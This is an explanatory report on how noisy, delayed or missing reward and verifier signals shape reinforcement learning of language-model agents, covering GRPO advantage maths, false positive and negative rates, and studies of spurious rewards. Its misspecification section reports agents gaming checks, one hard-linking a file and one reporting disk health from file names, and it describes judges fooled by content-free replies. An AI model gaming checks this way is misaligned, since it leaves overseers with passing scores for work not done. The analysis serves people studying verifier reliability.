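# Learning from noisy or delayed reward and monitoring signals in AI agents

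## What are reward and monitoring signals, and how do they go wrong?

An AI agent is a computer program that carries out a task by choosing a series of actions. It might fix a bug in code, fill in a form on a website, or work through a mathematics problem. Developers train and supervise agents with signals about their performance. For example, a test suite checks whether the edited code works, a second model grades an essay, a customer leaves a rating, or a monitoring program flags a suspicious command. Any of these signals can be wrong, late or absent. Some faults only slow an agent's learning, while others teach it the wrong behaviour, and telling them apart requires some knowledge of how a score changes the agent.

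### How an agent learns from reward

Reinforcement learning trains an agent on scores instead of worked examples. The agent faces a situation, acts, and receives a number called the reward. One complete attempt at a task is an episode, and the agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. In a language model, the policy is the model, which assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the question and the text so far. A 2,000-token answer is therefore an episode of 2,000 actions, often with a single reward at the end.

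Policy-gradient methods turn that reward into a change in the policy. The basic version, REINFORCE, moves the model's parameters along an average that Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, write in nearly this form:

gradient = average over sampled answers of [ R × Σₜ ∇ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ]

x is the question, yₜ is the token at position t, π is the probability that the policy gave to that token, and R is the reward. The term ∇ log π is the direction in which to shift the parameters to make the token more likely. The method samples an answer, scores it, and raises the probability of every token in it by an amount proportional to the score. It does not identify which tokens earned the reward, so it relies on many samples, over which tokens that appear mostly in high-scoring answers gain more than tokens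 that appear regardless of score.

With rewards of 0 and 1, this rule only pushes an answer's probability up. Practical methods therefore subtract a baseline, roughly the expected score on that question, from the reward. The result, called the advantage, makes the answer more likely if it is positive and less likely if it is negative, and its size sets the strength of the push.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) applies this to language models on tasks where software can check the result. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, traces the name to Tülu 3, a published training recipe, and the method's popularity to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. A component called the verifier scores each output. It may be an answer checker that uses fixed rules to compare the final answer with a reference answer, a set of unit tests that run the program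 the model wrote, or another language model that acts as a judge. Developers like RLVR because the reward is cheap and needs no human annotator, and because many assumed that an automatic check would be hard for a model to cheat.

DeepSeek-R1 paired such rewards with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which needs no separate model to supply the baseline. GRPO samples several answers to one question and compares each answer with its group:

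advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

(Implementations add a tiny constant so that the denominator is never zero.)

*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of wrongly rejected mathematics answers, used groups of eight answers. Suppose that four answers in such a group are right, four are wrong, and the verifier scores them all correctly. The group mean is 4/8 = 0.5 and the standard deviation is also 0.5, so each right answer gets (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1 and each wrong answer gets −1. If the verifier instead rejects one of the right answers because the model wrote "0.5" where the answer key has "1/2", the mean falls to 3/8 = 0.375 and the standard deviation to √(0.375 × 0.625) ≈ 0.484.

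| Answers | Advantage with correct scores | Advantage after one wrong rejection |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 (right) | +1.00 | +1.29 |
| 4 (right, but rejected) | +1.00 | −0.77 |
| 5, 6, 7, 8 (wrong) | −1.00 | −0.77 |

One error has changed all eight advantages. Training now pushes answer 4 down just as hard as it does the wrong answers. It also pushes the wrong answers down too little and the three remaining right answers up too much.

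A single verifier error has a larger effect on hard questions. If only one answer in eight is right, correct scoring gives it an advantage of +2.65 and each of the other seven −0.38. If the verifier rejects the right answer, all eight rewards are 0, every advantage is 0, and the model learns nothing from the question. Xu and colleagues observed this loss in practice. Early in training, their rule-based checker found no right answer for 50% of the questions, but when language models regraded the answers, the share was 35%. The opposite error is worse. If all eight answers are wrong and the verifier accepts one, that answer receives +2.65, the largest advantage possible in a group of eight with rewards of 0 and 1.

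### True reward, observed reward, and who reads the signal

The true reward of an output is the score it would get if it were judged without error against what the designers want. The observed reward is the score the agent receives. In the example above, answer 4 had a true reward of 1 and an observed reward of 0. Gupta and Joshi point out that defining the true reward already involves a choice. If the designers want sound reasoning as well as a right answer, a right answer reached through faulty steps has a true reward of 0, and an answer checker that accepts it has made an error.

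For rewards of 0 and 1 there are two ways to err. A false positive is a wrong output that the verifier accepts, and a false negative is a right output that it rejects. The rates have different denominators, which *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) spells out:

- false positive rate = wrong outputs accepted / all wrong outputs
- false negative rate = right outputs rejected / all right outputs

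Youden's J, a common one-number summary of a verifier's quality, is one minus the sum of its false positive and false negative rates. Much confusion in the literature comes from studies that calculate these rates with a different denominator, such as the number of rejections.

Reward is one kind of monitoring signal, a term that covers any report on an agent's behaviour or performance that reaches the agent or its overseers, whether or not anyone trains on it. Xin (2026) notes in *Where the Verifier Fails* that the same checkers supply rewards in mathematics training and produce the accuracy figures that developers publish. If such a checker rejects one in ten right answers on a benchmark, the published accuracy is a tenth too low, but the model is unchanged. The same errors in training change the model, and if they fall on a particular way of writing answers, the model drifts away from it.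 Repeated sampling and scoring are enough to cause this drift, without any understanding on the model's part.

The two uses can overlap. Overseers who compare ten training runs and keep the one with the fewest alarms have selected on the alarm signal, even though it was never used to compute a gradient. Errors in the signal then affect which agent they keep.

### Six faults

A signal can be misleading because of random noise, persistent label errors, systematic errors or misspecification, and it can also be delayed or missing.

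- Random noise: given whether the output is right, the error depends neither on the question nor on the output, and is drawn afresh each time. A flaky test, which passes or fails the same code by chance, comes close. To keep such tests out, the builders of *SWE-rebench V2* (2026), a collection of programming tasks, ran each candidate task three times and kept it only if the results did not change.
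- Persistent label error: a wrong reference answer or faulty test belongs to one question and gives the same error every time the question comes up. In *VerifierBench* (2026), which examined automatically written checkers for agent tasks, one checker's list of office items left out headphones, and so the checker failed all nine correct solutions to its task.
- Systematic error: the error depends on a feature of the question or output, so that an agent can learn to trigger or avoid it. One checker that Xin audited accepts 10,001 when the right answer is 10,000, because it tolerates a relative difference of one part in ten thousand. It accepted every off-by-one answer from that size upwards and none below it.
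- Misspecification: the reward differs from what the designers want even when the verifier measures exactly what it should. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes an agent that had to copy a disk image and instead created a hard link, a second name for the same file. The verifier checked that the file existed and matched byte for byte. It did, but there was no independent copy.
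- Delay: the score arrives long after the actions that earned it. A coding agent's change passes review on Monday and brings down a service three weeks later, when the agent has made hundreds of other changes.
- Missing readings: no score arrives. The checker with the generous tolerance crashed or gave up on 12.7% of the correct answers in Xin's main test.

These kinds of fault overlap in practice. A flaky test errs at random times but affects only one task, so its errors are not spread evenly over questions. Errors from weak unit tests look like random noise in a summary table but affect training differently. Zhang (2026) stresses in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* that a suite that misses a bug accepts the same wrong program every time the model writes it. Errors that are redrawn on each attempt cancel out over many attempts, but this kind keeps rewarding the same mistake. Gupta and Joshi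 cite a related measurement in which verifier failures had a correlation of 0.53 within groups of eight answers to the same question, although the question's difficulty may explain part of that.

Theorists often start with random errors because the algebra is simple. Cai and colleagues describe a verifier by two fixed numbers, its false positive and false negative rates, and call this a "deliberately lightweight abstraction", since real errors can depend on content. The choice of error model matters because, in the controlled training experiments of *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), the overall error rate predicted the outcome poorly, as it leaves out whether the errors follow a pattern.

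Missing readings are easy to mishandle. If the training code records a checker crash as a reward of 0, a crash on a correct answer becomes a false negative. If the code drops the case, the model trains only on questions the checker can handle. Missing readings can also distort evaluations. Xin observes that a checker that crashed on every input of some type would have a perfect false positive rate of 0.0% on that type, unless the evaluator counted crashes separately.

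Noise and misspecification both make the observed reward differ from the true one, but they need different fixes. Noise is error in measuring the intended quantity, so a better instrument or more readings will reduce it. In the disk image example, the measurement was correct. The files really were identical, and repeating the comparison would only confirm it. The designers wanted a second copy but had asked for byte equality, so the only fix is to check for something else. In another example from the same source, a disk-monitoring script ignored the diagnostic data and satisfied the checks by reporting each disk's health from its file name, "healthy_ssd" or "failing_hdd".

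Error rates alone do not show whether the measurement or the specification is at fault. Under Gupta and Joshi's definitions, the hard link is an ordinary false positive, because the verifier accepted an output that failed the designers' intention. A workable test is to imagine the same check carried out flawlessly. The measurement is at fault if the wrong score would disappear, and the specification if it would remain. Weak unit tests are hard to classify this way. Three tests for a function are a small sample of the behaviour the designers want, and whether to call the gaps poor measurement or a poor target is partly a matter of taste.

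### How common are the errors?

To motivate their work, Cai and colleagues cite findings that 38% of the answers a rule-based checker rejected were correct, and that language-model judges wrongly accept 35% to 66.8% of answers that begin with "Let's solve this problem step by step". The first figure is correct but easy to misread, and they misdescribe what the second one measures.

The 38% comes from Xu and colleagues, who had a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model write four answers to each of over 250,000 problems. Prime Verifier, a widely used checker, rejected 226,000 answers that were in the required format. Two other language models regraded these, and the researchers counted an answer as correct only if both judged it correct. By that standard, 87,000 of the rejected answers, or 38.5%, were correct. A manual check of 200 of those 87,000 found one mistake, so the count looks sound.

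The 38%, however, is the share of rejections that were mistaken, not the false negative rate. Suppose a checker sees 870 right answers and 130 wrong ones, and rejects all the wrong ones and 80 of the right ones. Of its 210 rejections, 38% are mistaken, but its false negative rate is 80/870, or about 9%. The error starts in the abstract of *TinyV*, which applies the 38% to all model-generated responses, and by 2026 Xin was citing "false-negative rates near 38%". During training, Xu and colleagues found that about 20% of all sampled answers were wrongly rejected. They had picked hard questions, partly by how often a model passed them, which may have favoured questions that the checker misgrades.

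The second figure comes from *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They gave judges the question, the reference answer and a reply with no content, such as a blank space, a colon or a stock opening phrase, and counted how often the judge marked the reply correct. The two ends of the range come from different judges and different replies. The 35% is GPT-4o's worst result on bare punctuation, and the 66.8% is the result for General-Verifier, a model trained specially for grading, on a single blank space. For the phrase that Cai and colleagues quote, GPT-4o accepted between 15.3% and 53.6% of replies across five test sets, and Qwen2.5-72B, an open model, accepted between 66.7% and 90.8%. General-Verifier accepted at most 4%. These replies consisted of the phrase alone, whereas Cai and colleagues' citation suggests wrong answers that open with it. The results show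 that judges can be very easy to fool with a particular trick, but they are little guide to how often judges pass an ordinary wrong answer.

A newer audit by Xin tests rule-based checkers one answer format at a time. Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that cannot change their meaning, such as adding a full stop or a line break, or turning a fraction into a decimal. Rejecting such a rewrite is always an error, so the audit needs no human or model to settle disputes. Across 307,420 verdicts, four widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the equivalent rewrites, depending on the checker. Even two settings of one library disagreed on 49.9% of the cases. In that library's default setting, whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures, which is somewhat encouraging because they are far easier to handle than algebra. Models do not produce all these rewrites equally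 often, so the percentages are useful for comparing checkers but do not predict the error rate in any given training run.

The next table puts several measurements on the two standard rates. MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition problems.

| Verifier and test material | False negative rate | False positive rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker, MATH-500 | 10.4% | 0% | Cai and colleagues, via Gupta and Joshi |
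| Language-model verifier, MATH-500 | 16.2% | 33.6% | Cai and colleagues, via Gupta and Joshi |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a trained reward model, on right answers and artificially corrupted ones | 39.2% | 2.0% | Gupta and Joshi |
| Four rule-based checkers, rewritten reference answers | 0–46.2% of those judged | 0–16.0% of off-by-one answers | Xin |
| GPT-4o as judge, replies without content | not applicable | 14.6% on average | Zhao and colleagues |

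Rule-based checkers mostly err by rejecting right answers, while language-model judges lean towards accepting wrong ones, though the reward model in the third row is an exception. *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern for rule-based checkers on four mathematics datasets. Over 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were right, but they rejected 14% of right answers on average, and up to 22% on the hardest dataset. Their false positive rate, the share of wrong answers they accepted, could still be above 1%. For example, if 900 of 1,000 answers are right and a checker accepts 774 of those and 7 of the 100 wrong ones, 99% of its acceptances are right but its false positive rate is 7%.

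Tests for code are harder to summarise because most audits count faulty tasks instead of wrongly scored outputs. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) examined 2,265 tasks in SWE-Gym, a set of real software repairs for training agents. It used two families of language models to look for tests that would reject a valid repair, and required them to support each finding with an alternative patch that followed the task description. The models judged 1,091 tasks (48%) to have such tests, and both families agreed on 963 of these. Sets built for evaluation also needed extensive repair. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) fixed or removed 480 of its predecessor's 731 tasks. There is less evidence on how often tests accept wrong patches. The much-quoted figure of 28.5% for the benchmark SWE-bench Verified comes from *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026), which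 covered 49 tasks.

The stricter tests that auditors use to check rewards are sometimes wrong too. Zhang trained a small coding model on tasks with about three tests each, then rechecked the accepted programs against roughly a hundred extra tests per task. The extra tests rejected 2,821 programs that had earned a reward, but only about 48% of these were actually wrong. The rest were rejected because of quirks in one of the two test suites. The shares of wrong programs were 45% and 63% for two other models. Counting every disagreement between two test suites as a false positive can therefore overstate false positives by a factor of two.

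Reference answers add errors that a better checker can't remove. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) manually checked 600 training examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning plain-language questions into database queries, and corrected 372 (62%). They regard faulty checkers as a largely fixable engineering problem and faulty annotations as a lasting one. Answers labeled incorrect may also be right. When they inspected a set of mathematics answers that earlier researchers had collected as incorrect, they excluded 16.4% because those answers might be correct.

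These rates all depend on the outputs the verifier judges, and training changes those outputs. Huang and colleagues found that a rule-based checker missed more right answers from strong reasoning models than from weaker ones, partly because only the strong models solve the questions whose answers are awkward to write down. The rates can change more for judges. Gupta and Joshi report that a verifier working without reference answers caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak model and 17% from a strong one, so the same verifier's false positive rate rose from 32% to 83%.

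## Which reward errors average out?

Training adds up many small updates, so a reward error that pushes one update the wrong way does little harm if other errors cancel it out. Whether they do depends on the average error for each possible answer and on how the learning algorithm uses the scores.

### Errors with the same average for every answer

Write the observed reward as the true reward R plus an error e. The REINFORCE gradient for an answer y then splits into two parts:

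average of [(R + e) × ∇ log π(y)] = average of [R × ∇ log π(y)] + average of [e × ∇ log π(y)]

The first part is the gradient that perfect scoring would give. If the error e doesn't depend on the answer, the second part is the mean error times the average of ∇ log π(y). That average is always zero because the probabilities of all possible answers sum to 1, so raising some must lower others, and the changes cancel when each answer is weighted by its probability under the model.

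For example, suppose a right answer should score 1 and a wrong answer 0, but a judge randomly adds or subtracts 1 each time. The right answer then scores 2 or 0, and the wrong answer scores 1 or −1. In the four equally likely combinations, the right answer's score minus the wrong answer's is 1, 3, −1 and 1. One comparison in four favors the wrong answer, but the average difference is 1, the same as without noise.

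The mean error does not have to be zero. A judge that scores every answer 0.2 too high leaves the average gradient unchanged, because the extra 0.2 multiplies the gradient of the answer's log-probability, which averages to zero over the model's own answers. *The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the same argument to show that subtracting a baseline adds no bias. The error does harm when its average differs between answers. If the judge adds 0.2 only to answers with bullet points, the model learns to write bullet points.

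Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, prove both halves of this for REINFORCE on tasks with many steps. With independent zero-mean noise, the gradient estimate stays right on average, and its extra variance is at most proportional to the variance of the noise divided by K, the number of episodes in the average. For a reward with a systematic bias, the expected squared error of the estimate is

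(variance of one episode's estimate) / K + (size of the gradient of the bias)²

Collecting more episodes shrinks only the first term. If the judge is biased, a developer who collects ten times as much data gets a more precise estimate of the wrong direction.

Averaging also affects how to spend a budget for ratings. Timor and colleagues show that the best price to pay for rating an episode is the one that minimises the price multiplied by the noise variance at that price. If doubling the price cuts the variance by less than half, many cheap ratings are better than a few careful ones. Averaging the ratings of two independent raters exactly halves the variance, so by this measure two raters on one episode are as good as one rater on each of two episodes. However, the budget in this analysis covers only the ratings. When the episodes themselves are expensive, as with a coding agent that works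 for an hour, there is more reason to rate each one carefully.

### Picking the highest of several noisy estimates

Policy-gradient methods weight each action by its score. Q-learning instead estimates each action's value, the total reward expected after taking it. Each time the agent acts, it moves that action's estimate towards the reward it received plus the highest estimate among the actions available next. Because this update uses the highest estimate, zero-mean noise biases the estimates upward.

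Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is off by +1 or −1 with equal probability. The higher estimate is +1 in three of the four combinations and −1 in one, so it averages 0.5 rather than 0. With ten actions worth 0 and normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages about 1.54. The agent then uses this inflated figure to update its estimate for the preceding action, so the error spreads to earlier steps of the task.

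*Factors of Influence of the Overestimation Bias of Q-Learning* (2022) states that Q-learning estimates "the expected maximum value of a state, instead of its maximum expected value". *Maxmin Q-learning* (2020) traces the finding that Q-learning overestimates values to Thrun and Schwartz in 1993 and van Hasselt in 2010. Van Hasselt argued that noise in the environment is enough to cause overestimation, even when the agent keeps a separate table entry for every action. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015), by van Hasselt and colleagues, adds that estimation errors from any source are enough, even if the estimates are right on average. *ADDQ* (2025) shows that noisy rewards are also enough by deriving a minimum size for the overestimate when rewards are normally distributed.

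Van Hasselt's remedy, double Q-learning, keeps two sets of estimates built from different experience. One set picks the action and the other supplies its value. In the two-action example, the first set still picks whichever action looks better, but the second set's error for that action is as likely to be −1 as +1, so the error averages 0. When the actions differ in value, the first set sometimes picks the worse one, so double Q-learning tends to underestimate the value of the best action. The 2015 version for neural networks, Double DQN, uses the current network to pick the action and an older copy of it to evaluate that action. The two networks are related, and *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes the correction as partial.

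This kind of overestimation shrinks as the estimates become more precise, unlike the error from a biased judge. If each of the ten estimates averages 100 independent readings instead of one, the overestimation drops from 1.54 to 0.15.

GRPO takes no such maximum during training, but developers often take one afterwards when choosing which model to keep. Suppose a team trains ten equally good models and keeps the one with the highest validation score, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of one percentage point. On average, the winner's score will overstate its accuracy by about 1.5 points. Retesting the winner on fresh questions removes this bias, for the same reason that a second set of estimates does in double Q-learning.

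### Pass/fail errors shrink the signal

When rewards are 0 or 1, a verifier's errors can only lower the reward for a right answer or raise it for a wrong one, so they cannot average to zero for every answer. The mean error is minus the false negative rate for right answers and plus the false positive rate for wrong ones. It therefore depends on the answer, which is the harmful case above.

For random noise, however, the damage takes a simple form. A right answer receives 1 − false negative rate on average, and a wrong answer receives the false positive rate. The difference between them is Youden's J, so both cases fit on one line:

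average observed reward = false positive rate + J × true reward

The false positive rate at the front is the same for every answer, so it drops out like the generous judge's 0.2, leaving the true reward multiplied by J. With 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, right answers average 0.8 and wrong answers average 0.1, so the gap is 0.7 instead of 1. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) prove in *Noise-corrected GRPO* that the average gradient is multiplied by exactly J in a variant of GRPO that subtracts the group mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. Standard GRPO also multiplies the average gradient by the standard deviation of clean rewards divided by that of noisy ones.

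A smaller gap takes more data to detect. Suppose a habit such as checking arithmetic raises a model's accuracy from 45% to 55%. We want enough answers with and without the habit for the difference in pass rates to be twice its standard error.

| Verifier | Pass rates without and with the habit | Answers needed for each |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect (J = 1) | 45% and 55% | about 200 |
| 10% false positives, 20% false negatives (J = 0.7) | 41.5% and 48.5% | about 400 |
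| 40% false positives, 40% false negatives (J = 0.2) | 49% and 51% | about 5,000 |

The number grows roughly as 1/J², so it is about 2 times as large at J = 0.7 as at J = 1, and about 25 times as large at J = 0.2. El Mansouri and colleagues find that the number of hand-checked answers needed to measure J to a given relative accuracy also grows roughly as 1/J².

The data requirement grows by a factor of 1/J², even though the average gradient is only scaled by J, because the random scatter around the average update does not shrink with it. Training for 1/J times as many steps covers the same distance on average but accumulates more scatter. Multiplying the learning rate by J and taking 1/J² times as many steps covers that distance with no more scatter than clean training.

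### A model of training with a noisy verifier

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) asked in *Rate or Fate?* whether this kind of noise only slows training or can change its final result. Their theory considers one question at a time. The model answers it in a few recurring ways, each right or wrong, and p is the share of its answers that are wrong.

The verifier accepts a share q of all answers, where q = (1 − false negative rate) − J × p. Rewards are 0 or 1, so their standard deviation is σ = √(q(1 − q)). After GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by σ, right answers have an average advantage of Jp/σ and wrong answers have one of −J(1 − p)/σ, a gap of J/σ.

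This gap shifts the log-odds of a wrong answer, log(p/(1 − p)), at a speed proportional to p(1 − p). That factor is largest when half the answers are wrong, and it is zero when all answers are right or all are wrong, because there is then nothing to compare. Turning the shift in log-odds into a change in p brings in p(1 − p) a second time, since a given shift in log-odds hardly moves a probability that is already close to 0 or 1. The result is

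dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

where t counts training steps and η is the learning rate.

If the model gets a question wrong half the time, p = 0.5 and p²(1 − p)² = 0.0625. With a perfect verifier, σ is 0.5 and the share of wrong answers falls by 0.125η per step. With 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, q is 0.8 − 0.35 = 0.45 and σ is 0.497, so the share of wrong answers falls by 0.088η per step, about 70% as fast as with a perfect verifier.

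Since every other factor in the equation is positive, the sign of J determines the direction of change. If J is above 0, the wrong share falls towards 0 however noisy the verifier is. If J is below 0, the wrong share rises towards 1, and more training makes the model worse. At J = 0 the average push is zero, but the model still changes at random because each group of answers is finite. Rad and colleagues compare this to genetic drift. These fluctuations shrink with the square root of the group size.

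Rad and colleagues sum up the case of J above 0 as "rate, not fate": noise changes the speed of learning but not its destination. As a rule of thumb, they say that J = 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps. (The equation they print for this has the speed ratio upside down, as 1/J.) The rule works near p = 0.5, but the equation implies much longer delays elsewhere. For the verifier with 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, it gives these speeds:

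| Share of answers that are wrong | Speed relative to a perfect verifier |
|---|---|
| 99% | 23% |
| 90% | 56% |
| 50% | 70% |
| 10% | 47% |
| 1% | 17% |

The slowdown at the bottom of the table comes from false negatives. When a model is nearly always right and the verifier is perfect, the rewards in a group hardly vary, so GRPO divides by a small standard deviation and penalises the rare wrong answer heavily. If the verifier rejects 20% of right answers, the standard deviation never falls much below 0.4, and that extra penalty disappears. In the long run, the wrong share after t steps falls in proportion to 1/t instead of 1/t², so cutting it tenfold takes ten times as many steps, compared with about three times as many with a perfect verifier. Starting from p = 0.5, the noisy verifier needs 1.7 times as many steps as a perfect one to bring the wrong share down to 10%, and 3.3 times as many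 to bring it down to 1%.

False positives are most harmful on questions that the model rarely gets right. Accepted wrong answers can outnumber accepted right ones on these questions, and they keep the standard deviation high while the model has few successes to learn from.

If p is exactly 1, the model never produces a right answer, and the speed is zero for any verifier because GRPO can only reinforce answers the model has sampled. Learning is also very slow if one answer in a thousand is right, when the equation gives about 1/4,000 of the speed at p = 0.5, even with perfect scoring. Rad and colleagues connect this to earlier findings that RLVR mainly makes a model more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve.

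The full theory allows several right and several wrong ways to answer. Common answers receive more updates than rare ones, so when J is above 0, the most common right method gradually replaces the other right methods. Among wrong answers, the common ones decline fastest and the mistakes become more evenly spread, which slows the decline in p somewhat. Noise changes the speed of these changes, but right answers lose variety even with perfect rewards.

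### The code-generation experiment

To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open language model, to write Python programs. The model wrote eight answers to each of 10,239 training problems on each pass through the data, and the researchers randomly corrupted the unit-test verdicts at chosen error rates. Each run lasted two passes, or 1,410 steps. They repeated each setting five times. The table gives the share of 594 held-out problems that the model solved on its first attempt. Before training, it solved about 12.8%.

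| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Solved after training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% | −12.6 |

The direction of learning follows the sign of J, as predicted. The model learned something even from a verifier that rejected 70% of correct programs. The experiment supports "rate, not fate" much less strongly, because every noisy run finished below the clean one and 1,410 steps are too few to tell whether the gap would have closed. Rad and colleagues say they remain agnostic about the long-run outcome.

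The collapse at J = −0.1 was also much steeper than the equation suggests. The model's performance fell four times as much as it rose in the better of the two J = 0.3 settings, even though the signal was only a third as strong. Rad and colleagues suspect that the failing models wrote longer answers, which ran into the length limit and automatically scored 0. Those extra false negatives would have lowered J further.

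In the two settings with J = 0.3, false positives did more damage than false negatives, so J does not capture everything. Rad and colleagues say that this agrees with their result on late convergence, but in that result false negatives cause the slow finish. The same equation's prediction for early training is a better explanation. At the model's starting accuracy of about 13%, the equation predicts learning at 52% of the clean speed with the false negatives and 23% with the false positives. Using groups of only eight answers narrows this difference, because many groups then contain no accepted answer, but does not reverse it. If this explanation is right, false positives are the worse error on hard questions, and false negatives should become the worse error once a model answers most questions correctly.

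### What "rate, not fate" depends on

The theory describes average movement in very small steps over unlimited time. Real runs have a fixed budget, so a run that learns at half speed ends with a worse model.

Many training runs also include a penalty for drifting away from the original model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two. Rad and colleagues left it out of their experiment. With the penalty, training settles where the effect of the reward balances the effect of the penalty, and noise weakens only the reward. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that the final accuracy is then strictly lower than with clean rewards, however long training lasts. For a model that starts at 50% accuracy and a verifier with 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, their formula gives a final accuracy of about 82% instead of nearly 100% when the penalty has a weight of 1. At a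 weight of 0.1, there is almost no loss.

J also has to be positive on each question, and a good average does not guarantee this. If the answer key to a question is wrong, the verifier rejects every right answer, so the false negative rate is 1 and J equals minus the false positive rate. If one key in ten is wrong and the verifier is otherwise perfect, overall J is still high, but on the questions with wrong keys, training pushes the model towards the key's wrong answer whenever the model produces it.

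Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, gives evidence that error rates do vary in this way. The 0.53 correlation mentioned earlier is Xin's, measured on 24,998 groups of a small Qwen model's answers to mathematics questions. With that correlation, eight answers average out errors only as well as about 1.7 independent ones, and sixteen only as well as 1.8, so adding questions helps more than adding answers per question. The correlation was close to zero for answers with units and 0.69 for answers with square roots. Xin does not separate the effects of hard questions and shared answer formats. If hard questions are the cause, errors may still be independent within each question, and Rad and colleagues' equation can hold with a different J for each. If formats are the cause, the verifier treats equally correct answers differently depending on how the model writes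 them.

That second possibility breaks the assumption the whole derivation depends on, that all wrong answers to a question are equally likely to be accepted and all right answers equally likely to be rejected. If the verifier always accepts one kind of wrong answer, that answer earns as much as a right one, and the model can learn to produce it even though J, averaged over all its answers, is well above zero.

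## How much reward noise do language models tolerate in training?

Published experiments seem to contradict each other, but much of the disagreement comes from differences in the kinds of errors, models and training lengths they used. In some, a language model scored almost as well after training on rewards that were 40% wrong, or even random, as after training on correct ones. In others, wrong answer keys lowered accuracy by up to 12 points.

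### Random and wrong rewards in mathematics

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in mathematics, with GRPO for 300 steps and varied only the rule for giving a reward of 1. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training.

| Which answers earn the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| Those that match the reference answer | +29.1 |
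| Those that match the model's most common answer before training | +27.1 |
| Those that match a wrong answer | +24.1 |
| A random half of all answers | +21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | +13.8 |

The researchers sampled 64 answers to each question from the model before training, used the most common one as the answer key, and kept only the questions on which it was wrong. The wrong keys were therefore mistakes the model already tended to make.

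A random reward has a J of 0, so Rad and colleagues' equation predicts no learning on average. In the revised version of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, a part of GRPO that the equation leaves out. Clipping limits how far one batch of answers can move the model. GRPO divides each token's current probability by its probability when the model wrote the answer. Once this ratio leaves a set band, such as 0.8 to 1.2, GRPO ignores updates that would move it further out but still applies updates that would bring it back.

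With random rewards, upward and downward pushes cancel inside the band, and outside it only the inward push remains. For example, a token that started at 2% leaves the band at 2.4%, after which random rewards can only push it back down. A token that started at 90% would have to reach 108%, which is impossible, so the upper limit never restricts it. Common tokens can therefore gain probability at the expense of rare ones, which strengthens the model's existing habits. In a related account, *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes clipped training on random rewards as mainly changing how varied the model's outputs are.

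Qwen2.5-Math often writes Python code as part of its reasoning, without running it. Before training, 65% of its answers to MATH-500 contained code, and these were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training on spurious rewards raised the share of answers with code to over 90%. The increase in code explains only part of the gain in accuracy. If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, a model that always wrote code would have scored 60.9%, but the model trained on random rewards reached 70.8%.

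Some of the remaining gain may come from a starting score that was too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu reviewed seven papers on reinforcement learning and found that most reported much lower scores for the models before training than standard evaluations did. Poor prompts, sampling settings and answer parsing can cause this. Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards*, a short review of the paper by Shao and colleagues, gives the disputed starting score as 64.3% instead of 49.4%. Measured from 64.3%, random rewards raised the score by 6.5 points and correct rewards raised it by 14.2.

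The model may also have seen the test questions before. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes unreliable results on Qwen models to contaminated test data, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces how spurious rewards activate the model's memorised answers. The results on AIME 2025, a competition set written after the models' training data ended, fit this explanation. Correct rewards had a clear advantage there, while the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

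These explanations limit what MATH-500 can show about noise in Qwen models. If random rewards score within 7.7 points of correct rewards, a noisy reward that still carries some information is unlikely to score much lower than correct rewards.

### Flipping the reward for a whole question

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model, on 57,000 mathematics problems and flipped some of the correct rewards. They used PPO, a policy-gradient method in which a second network estimates the baseline. The model answered each question four times, and the rewards for all four answers were flipped together. With 40% of questions flipped, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 5% to a peak of 72.0%, compared with 75.9% without noise. Training collapsed when 50% of questions were flipped.

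The rise from 5% overstates how much mathematics the model learned. Much of the improvement probably came from learning to present answers in the required form, since Shao and colleagues measured the same model at 41.6% before training.

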